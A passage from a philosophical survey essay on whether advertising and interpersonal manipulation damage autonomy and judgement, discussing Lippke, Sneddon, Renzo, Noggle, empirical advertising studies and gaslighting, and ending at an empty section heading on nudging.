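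Villarán (2017), in *Irrational Advertising and Moral Autonomy*, agrees with the philosopher Andrew Sneddon that writers on advertising ethics have taken a "shallow" notion of autonomy for granted. A few of the writers discussed here are exceptions. Crisp ends his paper by asking whether advertisers impose a distorted system of values in which success means consuming more. Aylsworth goes further in the case of Maya, holding that her news feed undermines her capacity to scrutinise her beliefs by showing her less and less that contradicts them. But her situation fits the conditions claim at least as well, because she might weigh opposing views competently if they reached her.

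## 1989 to the present: whether advertising weakens the ability to choose a way of life

In 1989 the philosopher Richard Lippke argued that Crisp had overestimated advertisers' power in one respect and underestimated it in another. Every advertisement has an explicit message, to buy a certain product, which most adults recognise and can resist. But nearly every advertisement also has what Lippke called implicit content, a set of beliefs and aspirations that make up the "consumer lifestyle", and people seldom examine it. A man may decide that the kitchen in a television advertisement costs too much, and still come away thinking that his family would eat together more often if they had a better kitchen.

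Crisp had called the spread of consumerist values a secondary question, but it is the main question in Lippke's *Advertising and the Social Conditions of Autonomy* (1989). If its argument is sound, advertising can damage people's ability to choose how to live even when they don't buy the advertised products.

### Lippke's premises

An outline of the paper in *Notes on the Ethics of Advertising* (2008) makes it possible to set out the argument as five premises:

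1. Autonomy depends on social conditions. People need to be able to think carefully and assess arguments, to know about other beliefs and ways of life, to have places where they can use these abilities, and to be free from coercion and manipulation.
2. Persuasive advertising is almost inescapable, and nearly all of it presents buying things as the normal way to live and to solve problems.
3. Hardly anyone presents an opposing view to the same audience.
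4. People absorb the implicit content without examining it, and many begin as children, before they are able to examine it.
5. Absorbing it discourages the skills, knowledge and motivation that autonomy requires.

Lippke supported the last premise by looking at how advertisers argue. They mention a product's good features and leave out the bad ones, twist the meanings of words, and offer ridiculous evidence for their claims. He thought audiences pick up "metamessages" from this, or lessons about how to treat what other people say. Someone who has watched advertisements for years may learn that it is fine to ignore contrary evidence, that it doesn't matter how one persuades people as long as it works, and that anything important should also be entertaining, and so may come to see patience and precision as unnecessary.

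Another of Lippke's metamessages is that nobody can be trusted. This cynicism seems to conflict with the willingness to accept shoddy proof that advertising supposedly also encourages, but people who believe no claims are as unable to tell good evidence from bad as people who believe them all. A researcher who measured only scepticism would therefore miss the damage Lippke had in mind.

Lippke valued autonomy partly because it makes people harder to dominate, and he thought that the economy benefited from people who lacked it, since a thriving consumer market needs willing consumers. Aylsworth quotes his claim that advertising "deadens individuals to a more extensive critical scrutiny of the institutions they live under". The economic benefit may explain why businesses tolerate the damage, but the argument that advertising weakens autonomy doesn't depend on it, because advertisers who only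 wanted to sell soap could weaken people's judgement by accident.

Lippke's argument combines two of the claims about damage. The main charge, a version of the conditions claim, is that advertising stops abilities from developing, as when a child never hears anyone question whether a new toy will make her happy. An example of the second claim, erosion, would be an adult who once followed long arguments but loses patience with them after years of thirty-second commercials.

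Most of Lippke's premises are empirical. What autonomy requires is largely a philosophical question, but a researcher could count the advertisements people see, code what they imply about a good life, and look for opposing views. Lippke's example of a missing opposing view was a public service announcement warning viewers about advertisers' tactics. This fairly describes American commercial television at the time, but it leaves out other sources of opposing views, such as novels, sermons and grandparents.

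The last two premises are the hardest to establish, because they are about causes. Lippke inferred what people learn from advertisements by analysing their content. This is weak evidence, because people don't necessarily adopt the behaviour they see. Few viewers of detective dramas, for example, conclude that murder is a sensible way to settle a dispute.

### Deep autonomy

In 2001, Andrew Sneddon made this kind of worry more precise by distinguishing shallow autonomy, which is making autonomous choices, from deep autonomy, which is being an autonomous person. Deep autonomy depends on what the philosopher Charles Taylor calls strong evaluation, the ability to reconsider one's whole idea of a good life as well as particular desires.

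A lawyer might have shallow autonomy without the deep kind. She reads the reviews before she buys a car, pays a fair price and is glad that she wants it. But she has never been able to seriously consider working half as much and owning no car. A monk might have only the deep kind. He thought hard about other ways of life before he entered the monastery, but a silly advertisement has just persuaded him to buy the wrong sandals.

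According to Aylsworth, Sneddon held that people can evaluate their lives well only if they are open to other ways of living and have a language rich enough to describe them. A person whose only words for a good life are "successful" and "comfortable" will struggle to say what could be good about a monk's life. Sneddon argued that advertising damages both this openness and this language by promoting a consumerist outlook.

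Sneddon's explanation, which *Irrational Advertising and Moral Autonomy* quotes at length, is that advertisers benefit when people are alike. People have to know about another way of life to be open to it, and they often learn about it by seeing it represented somewhere. But an advertisement succeeds by getting many people to do the same thing, which is easier when they are already similar. Sneddon presented this as reasonable speculation. One clear difficulty is that businesses also make money from differences, for example by selling tents to people who want to escape from civilisation. Sneddon could answer that the campers are still learning to express themselves by shopping. He would need evidence about how the campers think to support that answer, because the variety of things on sale is compatible with either view.

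### Obeying one's thirst

Villarán's *Irrational Advertising and Moral Autonomy* adopts Sneddon's complaint about shallow autonomy but draws on Immanuel Kant instead of Taylor. For Kant, a person is autonomous when she acts on a principle that she could will everyone to follow, and does so because it is her duty. If she acts from desire, her will is heteronomous, meaning something other than her own moral reasoning governs it.

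Villarán discusses "irrational advertising", which exploits a weakness in its audience instead of appealing to reason. He reads Sprite's slogan "Obey your thirst" as an order, and argues that irrational advertising as a whole amounts to a more general one, "Obey your happiness". Nike's "Just do it" and Diesel's "Be stupid" are further examples. Some advertisers even approve of wrongdoing. In 2013 Reebok ran a local campaign with the slogan "Cheat on your girlfriend, not on your workout".

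Kant's standard is so demanding that it makes a poor test of advertising. A woman who reads six reviews and then buys the most reliable washing machine is also acting on a desire, so her purchase isn't autonomous in Kant's sense either. Aylsworth agrees with Crisp that the standard is too demanding. He adds that an advertisement can work on desire and still lead people to do what duty requires, as when pictures of starving children move someone to give to famine relief. Villarán can reply that advertising is dangerous because it teaches people that wanting something is reason enough to do it, which a famine appeal doesn't teach. This is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on what audiences learn, as Lippke's does.

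Villarán admits that nobody can prove with complete certainty that this kind of advertising is damaging people's moral autonomy, but offers three "hints" that it is. First, companies spend more than five hundred billion dollars a year on advertising, which they presumably wouldn't do if it failed. Second, a typical adult may come across about 600 advertisements a day, and small effects eventually add up. Third, the surrounding culture is materialistic and devoted to pleasure, as one would expect if the advertising had worked.

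The hint about culture is the weakest, because a materialistic society would produce materialistic advertising whether or not the advertising had any effect. The comparison with water and stone assumes that the effects of repeated exposure build up, but repetition can also make people stop paying attention. The hint about money is better, because it relies on the judgement of people with a lot to lose, and economists have since been able to check it.

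### Church, school and supermarket

In 2003 Anne Cunningham asked how advertising differs from other institutions that promote a set of beliefs, such as churches, schools and democratic governments. On her reading of Sneddon, they would all undermine autonomy. She also objected that he reserves autonomy for the few people who constantly reflect on the meaning of life.

Aylsworth thinks this may misrepresent Sneddon. Autonomy comes in degrees, and Sneddon may require only the ability to question one's deepest commitments, which a person can have and rarely use. Holding an ideology also doesn't make someone unfree, since she may have come to it autonomously. A Catholic who kept her faith after arguing about it with atheists is in a different position from one whose parents punished every question.

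This answers Cunningham's charge that Sneddon must condemn every church, but other influences still matter to the argument. A child who hears every Sunday that riches are worthless has an alternative to consumerism, so Lippke's third premise is false for her. Critics of advertising therefore need to show how it affects people who are also influenced by families, teachers and perhaps a religion. They could argue that these influences are weaker than they look because parents and teachers grew up with the same advertisements, but that claim would also need empirical evidence.

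Barbara Phillips makes a related objection in *In defense of advertising* (1997). She accepts that people now value consumption above other things, use goods to meet social needs, and are less satisfied with their lives, but she blames capitalism for all three. Villarán replies that advertising mostly serves corporations, so it shares any blame that capitalism deserves. *Irrational Advertising and Moral Autonomy* reports that Phillips recommends education and more advertising for other systems of values. She thereby concedes something to Lippke, because these remedies would be pointless if people already heard enough about those values.

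Advertisers also compete with one another, which Hayek had used to argue that none of them determines what people want. That argument is weaker against Lippke, because rival brewers can disagree about whose beer is best and still agree that beer makes a party. John Waide thought the quibbles over brands mattered less than the message that the advertisements shared, "You are what you own".

Critics of advertising may just dislike consumerism and have mistaken a way of life they find shallow for one that is unfree. Cunningham argues that capitalist values can be an authentic part of who someone is, and that advertising is unlikely to make people act against their beliefs because those beliefs are already capitalist. Lippke would draw the opposite conclusion from this agreement between advertising and belief, because advertising may have shaped the standards by which people approve of their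 desires, as it did Elena's. Villarán objects that Cunningham's reasoning would also imply that Nazi propaganda did not violate the autonomy of convinced Nazis.

So we cannot tell whether a person is free from whether her desires agree with her values, or from what those values are. As with Elena, it matters more whether she can take an opposing view seriously. Two neighbours might both spend every Saturday shopping. One lived in a commune for two years and left because she missed nice clothes, and she can still explain what her friends there see in it. The other cannot imagine why anyone would live like that unless they had failed at something. Only the second neighbour seems to lack deep autonomy, even if the two own the same clothes, so a critic who condemns both is objecting to their taste.

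### What advertising sells

In 1994 the business ethicist Michael Phillips defended manipulative advertising as the lesser of two evils. He feared that if people gave up their consumerist habits, society would become unstable and government more authoritarian. In *Ethics and Manipulation in Advertising*, Michael Phillips (1997) conceded that advertising would almost certainly be unethical if it manipulated people as successfully as its critics claimed. But he argued from a large body of research that the critics vastly overrated its power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he still accepted that some advertising is manipulative.

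Much stronger evidence on sales has appeared since. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) estimated the effect of television advertising on sales of 288 brands of packaged goods, such as Diet Coke. They combined weekly sales from 12,671 American stores between 2010 and 2014 with records of how many households in each local television market had seen each brand's advertisements.

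Such a study is difficult mainly because companies advertise where and when they already expect to sell. If a soup company advertises in winter, sales and advertising will rise together even if nobody watches the advertisements. Shapiro and colleagues therefore adjusted for the store, the season, the month and the prices of the brand and its competitors. They then relied on variation in advertising that was partly due to chance. Companies buy as much as 80% of their television time well in advance, often in bulk, so they don't fully control how much advertising reaches a particular city in a particular week. As a check, the researchers compared counties on either side of a border between two television markets, where similar shoppers see different amounts of advertising. The results were nearly the same.

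They reported the effects as elasticities, meaning the percentage change in current and future sales from a 1% increase in advertising. The median was 0.014 and the mean 0.023. At the median, a brand that doubled its television advertising would sell only about 1% more. Earlier surveys of published research had found averages above 0.15, which would mean an increase of roughly 11%. Two thirds of the 288 estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, about 26% were clearly positive, and 7% were clearly negative.

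The low figures are credible partly because older experiments also found a small effect. Between 1982 and 1988, researchers randomly varied which advertisements reached different households, and the average elasticity for established products was 0.05. That is higher than the newer figure but far below the published averages. The newer study also covers mostly established products, so advertising might have a much larger effect for a new brand, or for something people buy once in ten years.

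These findings undermine Villarán's suggestion that companies' spending on advertising is a sign that it works. Shapiro and colleagues calculated that more than 80% of the brands were losing money on their last dollars of advertising, and that only a third profited from their advertising as a whole. Companies appear to have overestimated what television advertising of groceries did for them, a possibility Villarán had considered and found implausible. The researchers suggest that managers may have relied on poor analyses or feared for their careers if the advertising turned out to be unprofitable.

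The same findings are much weaker evidence against Lippke's argument, because advertising could affect sales only slightly and still have a large effect on values. Suppose that advertisements for two colas cancel out, leaving sales of each unchanged, but everyone who sees them becomes a little surer that a good evening requires buying something. Michael Schudson writes in *Advertising as Capitalist Realism* that advertising may shape people's values even where it has little effect on their buying habits.

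The design of the 2021 study would also hide such an effect. The study compared higher and lower levels of advertising for the same brand, among people who had all grown up with advertising. To isolate the effect of each brand's campaign, it had to adjust for changes that affected the whole country at once, and that adjustment would have removed any nationwide change in how people think about a good life.

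A large effect on sales would not have proved Lippke right either. An advertisement announcing that a medicine now costs half as much could double its sales, and the buyers would have judged well. The dispute is about whether people could have seriously considered living differently, which sales figures don't measure.

### Learning to recognise a sales pitch

Advertising might improve some of the abilities that Lippke thought it damaged. In 1994 Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model, which describes how people learn to recognise and cope with attempts to persuade them. A shopper who has heard "last one in stock" at three different shops may begin to treat it as a tactic instead of a fact. If people learn in this way, years of exposure should make them better at resisting sales tactics, at least those they have met before.

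Children are a useful test because researchers can observe them while they are still learning. *Strengthening Children's Advertising Defenses* (Rozendaal, Buijs and van Reijmersdal, 2016) reports that most children can tell television advertisements from programmes by about the age of eight. Understanding what advertisers are trying to do takes longer. In a 2011 experiment reviewed in *Advertising and Young People's Critical Reasoning Abilities* (Packer, Croker and colleagues, 2022), Carter showed a McDonald's commercial to 594 Australian children aged four to twelve. Older children did better, and more children understood that the commercial was meant to sell something than that it was meant to change what they thought. Even among eleven- and twelve-year-olds, only 40% understood this persuasive purpose.

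Advertising is harder to spot inside entertainment. In South Korea, An (2019) showed 556 children aged seven to eleven pictures of a game featuring a coffee chain's ice cream and sandwiches. The younger children were less likely than the older ones to recognise it as advertising and to be sceptical.

Recognising an advertisement doesn't seem to protect children much from its influence. Packer and colleagues reviewed 38 articles on people aged six to seventeen and pooled nine studies that measured attitudes. Young people who saw advertisements for unhealthy products liked the brands or products more than those who saw neutral advertisements or none, and the review found no sign that greater understanding reduced the effect. In a Belgian study of 180 children, older children were better at identifying an advertisement for a games console within a film, but children's understanding of advertising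 was unrelated to how much they liked the brand.

Teenagers were also susceptible to advertising. In an American experiment with 3,665 people aged thirteen to seventeen, those who watched four e-cigarette commercials had more favourable attitudes to e-cigarettes afterwards than those who watched none. Many rules on food advertising protect children only up to the age of twelve, and these results suggest that the limit is too low.

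One explanation is that children have the relevant knowledge but do not use it. Rozendaal and colleagues tested this with 159 Dutch children aged eight to ten, who watched part of a popular series followed by commercials, including one for Nutella. Before the commercials, a cartoon monster told some of the children that commercials want people to like and buy their products, and told others that commercials are not always fair and sometimes say untrue things. A control group heard no warning.

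The warning about selling had no useful effect, although similar warnings had worked on adults in earlier research. The warning about untruths made the children more sceptical of the Nutella commercial, and the more sceptical children wanted the product less. In terms of autonomous judgement, the children already had the capacity for doubt before the warning but needed a reason to use it.

Children can, however, become more doubtful of commercials without becoming better at judging them. The researchers did not test whether the children could tell an honest commercial from a dishonest one. A child who has learned to distrust all commercials equally will want less chocolate spread, which may be good for her, but she has also learned something like Lippke's metamessage that nobody can be trusted.

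The research on children gives mixed support to Lippke's argument as a whole. It supports his view that children are easily influenced before they can judge what they see. But children's understanding of advertising improved with age in Australia, Belgium and South Korea, where they see a great deal of it, so advertising evidently doesn't stop that understanding from developing, though it might slow it down or speed it up. Packer and colleagues could not pool any results on whether advertising affects young people's understanding, and the experiments they reviewed measured responses to particular advertisements, not to advertising throughout childhood.

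A better test would compare children from two similar regions, only one of which had banned advertising to children for many years. When they were young adults, researchers could ask them to assess unfamiliar arguments unrelated to products and to explain why someone might choose a life unlike their own. If those who grew up with the advertising did worse, Lippke would have the kind of evidence he needs for his last premise. If they did equally well but owned more consumer goods, advertising would have changed what they wanted but not their ability to choose a way of life.

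## 1996 to the present: whether manipulation damages reasoning or makes use of it

Lippke and Sneddon inferred that the advertising surrounding people damages their abilities. Philosophers who study manipulation more generally have usually started with one person manipulating another and asked how the influence works. If manipulation stops a person from reasoning, a life full of it could well impair her ability to reason. But if it works through her reasoning, the claim that it does lasting damage needs a further argument.

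Noggle observed in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) that people who would never rob or assault anyone often manipulate their friends and families, and that philosophers had written surprisingly little about manipulation. In one of his examples, Gretel wants Lebanese food for dinner and Hansel wants Chinese. They have agreed to take turns choosing, and tonight is Gretel's turn, but Hansel sulks in the hope that she will give in.

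### Getting past a person's reason

Joseph Raz wrote in *The Morality of Freedom* that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". This could describe damage to one decision or to the ability to make decisions. Forged evidence perverts a trial without reducing the judge's knowledge of the law, but ten years of taking bribes might change how the judge reasons in other cases.

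Many writers describe manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Hypnosis is the clearest example. If Hansel could hypnotise Gretel into craving dumplings, she would develop the craving without weighing any reasons. Noggle retells a story about B. F. Skinner, the psychologist known for his work on conditioning, whose students supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door. Before long he was lecturing from the hallway. Nothing in the story suggests that Skinner became a worse thinker, since he could still have found the flaw in a colleague's experiment.

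Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason is too strict. Noggle's entry on manipulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this definition would exclude all the everyday tactics in its example of Irving trying to influence Tonya. A person can see that someone is sulking, know what he wants, and think about whether to give in. A guilt trip works on someone who asks herself whether she has treated another person badly, and nagging works on someone who considers how pleasant it would be if the nagging stopped.

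A looser version requires only that the influence be hidden, but nagging can be manipulative and is hard to miss. Another counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, which is too broad because it includes influences few people would call manipulative. For example, gruesome pictures of diseased lungs may tell smokers nothing new, an appeal to the Golden Rule asks people to imagine how an action would feel to someone else, and a job applicant's suit gives the interviewer almost no evidence of how he usually dresses.

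### Tricks, pressure and mistakes

Noggle proposed in 1996 that to act manipulatively is to try to lead someone astray by moving her beliefs, desires or emotions away from their ideals. On his view, a belief should be true, and a person should attend to it when it is relevant. Her desires should match what she thinks she has most reason to do. An emotion should suit the situation and draw her attention to what matters in it. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes this trickery account as the most influential account of manipulation.

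Hansel's sulking need not change any of Gretel's beliefs, since she already knew what he wanted. He uses her sympathy to make his wishes seem more important than they should on a night when the choice is hers. Noggle borrows the philosopher Ronald de Sousa's idea that emotions direct attention, as when fear makes someone notice an approaching tornado. Hansel's tactic therefore depends on Gretel's sympathy working normally, and it would fail with someone less sympathetic.

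Claudia Mills had offered a similar account in 1995, in which the manipulator presents bad reasons disguised as good ones. Her account fits lies, such as telling Gretel that the Lebanese restaurant has closed, but Noggle objects that it does not fit tactics in which the manipulator offers no reasons. In 2014 Anne Barnhill added that manipulation typically makes people fall short of ideals for belief, desire and emotion in ways that are not in their own interest. On her view, if Hansel sulked to keep Gretel away from a restaurant, this would be a less typical case of manipulation if the restaurant had twice made her ill, even if he sulked in exactly the same way.

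These philosophers also disagree about who sets the ideals. Noggle and Mills go by what the manipulator himself thinks is true, relevant or appropriate, an approach Werner (2024) names in the title of *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. If Hansel sincerely believes, as many children do, that his wishes matter more than other people's, then on Noggle's account he is selfish but not manipulative. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, under which Hansel could be manipulative too.

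Gretel faces the same sulk whichever standard is used, so an account based on intention cannot settle whether manipulation damages people. A manipulative act can fail and leave its target unharmed, and a sincere fanatic, who manipulates nobody on Noggle's account, might still do lasting harm to a child's judgement.

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a different kind of manipulation in their 1986 book on informed consent. For example, a patient who is not convinced that a drug is the best course might take it because the doctor has made clear that a refusal would be upsetting. Refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly hard, and the patient need not believe anything false. On this pressure account, manipulation differs from coercion only in applying less pressure.

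In a 2025 book, Noggle tried to cover both trickery and pressure with one definition. His Mistake Account treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake may be a false belief or an unsuitable emotion, or it may be akrasia, which is acting against one's own judgement of what is best. Noggle argues that manipulative pressure works by inducing akrasia.

Nagging shows what the new account adds. Gretel might decide that a peaceful evening is worth more to her than Lebanese food. Or she might think that she ought to hold out, because otherwise Hansel will do this every time, and then give in anyway. Only in the second version does she make a mistake by her own lights. If each account were a complete definition of manipulation, they would classify Hansel's possible tactics as follows:

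| What Hansel does | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Pressure | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypnotises Gretel into an irrational craving for Chinese food | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tells her falsely that the Lebanese restaurant has closed | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sulks, so that his wishes seem more important than they are | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nags until she gives in against her better judgement | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
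| Nags until she decides that peace is worth more to her | No | No | Yes | No |

Most defenders of the pressure account would not mind the two refusals in their column, because they hold only that pressure is one form of manipulation. The last row is more awkward for Noggle. A woman who gives in to her partner's nagging every week may be right that the peace is worth it, and most people would still say that he manipulates her. Noggle could answer that giving in every week is a mistake even if giving in on a given evening is not. But giving in every week might not be a mistake either, if she has good reasons to stay with him and he will never change.

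None of this implies that the target's abilities get worse. A chess player who falls into a trap has made a mistake but has not become a weaker player, and she may avoid the trap next time. *Manipulation and Influence* (Dunstan 2023) gives the example of Sarah, who is trying to cut down on alcohol. Her friend Percy keeps buying her drinks and calls her ungrateful when she tries to refuse, and she ends up drunk. Michael Cholbi suggested in 2014 that manipulation of this kind could work through ego depletion, a supposed exhaustion of self-control after repeated use. Psychologists have had trouble replicating ego depletion. Even if it is real, it passes, like tiredness, and Sarah should have her self-control back by the next day.

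### An ability that manipulators need

Massimo Renzo's *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025) comes close to reversing the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. Renzo argues that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons. As a result, they either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. But the manipulator does this through the person's own ability to act on reasons, which Renzo writes "is not extinguished, but exploited", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

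The lie about the restaurant depends on Gretel's sound reasoning. She infers that they cannot eat there, remembers that the next Lebanese restaurant is an hour away, and concludes that Chinese food is the sensible choice. A worse reasoner might have gone to the restaurant anyway and found it open. Shakespeare's Iago similarly depends on Othello's reasoning. As Noggle reads the play, Iago only insinuates that Othello's wife is unfaithful, and Othello comes to believe it after he himself treats a misplaced handkerchief as evidence.

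Renzo uses this picture to explain why manipulation is wrong. Kant held that people must never treat one another's humanity merely as a means, and by humanity he meant chiefly the ability to reason and set one's own goals. Mills had written that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers". Renzo adds that manipulators use the target's own agency to achieve their aims. He thinks this holds even when the manipulator means well, because someone who tricks a friend into pursuing the friend's own goal has still decided for her whether and how to pursue it.

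If Renzo is right, the single-decision claim follows fairly easily. Gretel has not judged for herself which restaurant to go to, because Hansel rigged the reasons in advance. But it doesn't follow that she will judge badly tomorrow. Hansel's manipulation relies on her ability to reason, and he has no particular motive to damage it.

Renzo's view also doesn't rule out erosion. It describes the target's ability to reason at the time of the manipulation, and only observation could show how ten years of manipulation would affect that ability. A manipulator who plans to manipulate the same person again also has mixed motives. Hansel needs Gretel to keep drawing conclusions from what he tells her, but he would be better off if she stopped calling restaurants to check it.

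The encyclopedia entry adds that there are several notions of a reason, which raises another problem. If Gretel responds well to her reasons as long as she follows the evidence she has, the lie does not interfere with her response, and Renzo's account misses it. If she responds well only when she does what the facts support, the account covers the lie. But a person can then respond badly to her reasons without any fault in her reasoning, which makes it even harder to conclude that manipulation damages an ability.

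The definition in *Defining Manipulation* (2025) leaves a similar gap. It describes manipulation as influence that does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice, but a person can fail to respect a capacity without harming it. A man who interrupts a colleague throughout a meeting does not respect her ability to speak, but he does not damage it.

### What an autonomous person would accept

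Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that the duty not to manipulate people has relatively little to do with autonomy. Her first reason is that the target of manipulation still makes a choice. Hansel's plan, for example, works only if Gretel decides to go to the Chinese restaurant. Her second reason is that autonomous people would not reject all manipulation. She thinks much of it is benign and even valuable, and her main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate by manipulative means. Someone on a third date may try to seem less eager than he is, and the other person may later be glad that he did.

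The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers replies to both arguments. A false belief may leave someone's values and reasoning untouched and still prevent her from achieving an end she chose for herself, as when Gretel wanted Lebanese food and did not get it. This is plausibly a loss of autonomy of some kind. The reply seems right, but it concedes that her reasoning is intact. Buss and Renzo largely agree that it is, but disagree about whether manipulation still wrongs her as a rational agent. Buss's first argument works only if making a choice is enough for autonomy. If autonomy requires assessing the reasons for oneself, choosing is not enough. Nadia chose the car with the failing gearbox, but the salesman's lie had kept her from looking at the service history.

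The reply to Buss's second argument is that the manipulation autonomous people would accept is not the wrongful kind. Aylsworth makes a similar point about the smoker who asks a hypnotist for help. People can also accept manipulation in small amounts without agreeing to more. For example, a woman who enjoyed some deliberate reticence on a third date has not agreed to settle every later disagreement that way.

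In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Shlomo Cohen takes a more favourable view of manipulation than Buss. He denies that it is even *pro tanto* wrong. An act is *pro tanto* wrong if there is always something wrong with it, even when other considerations justify it overall. Cohen argues that no feature that would make manipulation wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He describes manipulation as a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand one another where rational persuasion would fail. For example, a host who knows that one of her guests is terrified of strangers might help him relax by seating him next to a man who laughs at everything.

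Whether this host manipulates anyone depends on the definition. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the first chapter of Cohen's book, raises the suspicion that no definition can capture manipulation. In the book he treats manipulation as a matter of degree. An influence is more manipulative the more it has features such as exploiting a psychological weakness or hiding how it works. By that measure the host manipulates her guest a little. Noggle would probably say she does not manipulate him at all, since she is trying to reduce a fear she thinks is excessive. In 1996 he called such influence non-rational counselling, giving the example of a psychologist who uses conditioning to align a patient's desires with the patient's existing beliefs.

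The disagreement is partly about what the word "manipulation" covers. Cohen uses it broadly enough to include some ways of calming a panicking guest, who can then follow the conversation and form a fair opinion of the people at the table. On this usage, some manipulation helps people to judge, so a critic who believes that manipulation weakens judgement has to say which kinds do so.

Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right, never simply because it is manipulation. A swindler who poses as a police officer to get at a woman's savings infringes her right to her property. Hansel, who sulks to get his preferred dinner, breaks an agreement that gave Gretel the choice of restaurant. Gibert's view is harder to defend when no such right is obvious. If Hansel and Gretel had made no agreement and hardly knew each other, sulking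 would still seem a shabby way to get the dinner he wanted.

*Manipulation in Work and Play* criticises Gibert's evidence because her examples of manipulation that wrongs nobody come from legal advocacy, negotiation and games, where people already dispute whether manipulative tactics are acceptable. The paper also argues that a more serious question is whether manipulation is wrong by default.

If Gibert is right, the wrongness of an act of manipulation is no evidence that it damaged anyone's judgement. A barrister who plays on the jurors' pity may wrong the other side and still leave the jurors as capable of judgement as before. One of the rights that manipulation can infringe might be a right not to have one's judgement damaged, but a critic would have to show the damage before condemning an influence on that ground.

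### Manipulation that leaves someone more autonomous

Manipulation can also be followed by better judgement, the opposite of what the erosion claim describes. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and makes her better at critical reflection. Suppose he hints, falsely, that all the clever students take logic. Her decision to enrol is less autonomous than it could have been, but two years later she is much better at judging arguments.

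However, the class improved her judgement, while the false hint only led her to enrol. She should be compared with a student who enrolled after honest advice. That student would probably learn as much, and perhaps more if she worked harder at a subject she had chosen for good reasons. The example still shows that an influence can spoil one decision and be followed by better judgement.

In the other example, Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but now feels tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her, such as exaggerating how much her friends would disapprove. His manipulation seems justified overall, yet an honest way of helping would have been better. People who think that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy can explain both reactions, because Irving undermines Tonya's autonomy for a short time but increases it in the long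 run.

That explanation is convincing if Irving does this once or twice. If he does it whenever she hesitates, Tonya may stay away from her partner for years without getting better at keeping a difficult resolution. She would also depend on a friend who has learned how to steer her, which is uncomfortably like the situation she left.

### Gaslighting

Gaslighting means manipulating someone into doubting her own judgement, memory or perception. The word comes from the film *Gaslight* (1944), in which a husband makes his wife believe that she is losing her mind. Irving was gaslighting Tonya when he used her past mistakes to make her doubt her judgement. Gaslighting is the strongest case for the erosion claim. Kate Abramson argues in *On Gaslighting* (2024) that the gaslighter wants his target both to feel incapable of forming sound beliefs and reactions and to become so.

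Hansel could use the tactic over dinner by telling Gretel that she chose the restaurant last time, although she remembers that he did. If he says it once, he causes at most a false belief about one evening, and she can still look for evidence, such as the receipt.

But suppose he does it about many things, such as what she said to his mother and whether she locked the door. He treats each supposed error as part of a pattern and reminds her of the times she really was wrong. Gretel now falsely believes that her memory is unreliable. Given that belief, she sensibly relies on her memory less and asks somebody else what happened, usually Hansel.

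Some invented figures show how much difference this can make. Suppose that Gretel at first thinks her own memory of such things is right 95% of the time and Hansel's 80%. They disagree about who chose last time, and she has nothing else to go on. If she treats their errors as independent, her memory gives odds of 19 to 1 for her version and his gives 4 to 1 against it. The combined odds are 4.75 to 1 in her favour, so she should be about 83% confident in her version. A year later she puts her own memory at 60% and his at 95%. Although she weighs the evidence correctly both times, the same calculation now gives her only about 7% confidence.

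Her doubt then becomes hard to correct. She would once have taken a clear memory that contradicts Hansel as evidence that he was lying, but now she takes it as another symptom of her bad memory, so the more often he lies, the worse she thinks her memory is. She also checks less, because checking seems pointless when she expects to get it wrong. She may even stop mentioning these disagreements to friends out of embarrassment and so lose the people most likely to tell her that her memory is fine, a loss that fits the conditions claim.

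By this stage Hansel no longer needs to sulk, nag or invent a closed restaurant, and can simply say that it is his turn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that gaslighting may make people more vulnerable to further manipulation in this way. It suggests the same of "negging", in which the manipulator makes someone feel bad about herself and then presents the choice he wants as a way to feel better. Other people can exploit this vulnerability too. If a landlord tells Gretel that she agreed to a higher rent, she may believe him, although Hansel has never discussed the rent with her.

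For as long as Gretel believes the lie about her memory, it weakens her ability to trust her own judgement to the right degree, which autonomous judgement requires. One might object that her abilities are undamaged and she merely has a false belief about them, since her reasoning in the example is faultless, as Renzo would expect. But the lie misleads her whenever she has to rely on her memory, whereas a lie about a restaurant would mislead her only about where to eat. The usual distinction between leftover misinformation and a weakened ability therefore doesn't apply here.

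The objection is still relevant to how easily she might recover. If her trouble is mainly a false belief, good evidence could correct it, and she might soon judge as well as before. But she may also need practice if she has gone years without checking anything for herself.

The philosophers who argue that gaslighting erodes judgement offer a plausible mechanism and recognisable examples, but no measurements of how victims judge new questions later. Such measurements would be hard to interpret, because gaslighting often occurs in relationships that also involve fear and isolation, either of which could damage a person's confidence. A fair study would compare victims with people who had been through equally frightening and isolating relationships in which nobody attacked their judgement.

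Feminist philosophers have extended the idea from couples to whole societies, arguing that patriarchy manipulates women into doubting their own judgement of reality. But critics of manipulation can encourage the same kind of doubt. In 2015 Sarah Skwire accused the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who had written a book about manipulative sales practices, of "contempt for the decisions made by people who are poorer". She thought they were too quick to see manipulation when people made choices that the two economists would not have made. Whether or not that was fair to Akerlof and Shiller, a friend who tells Gretel that Hansel has ruined her judgement gives her another reason to distrust it, and would do better to help her find the receipt.

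## 2008 to 2020: whether constant nudging weakens people's ability to decide

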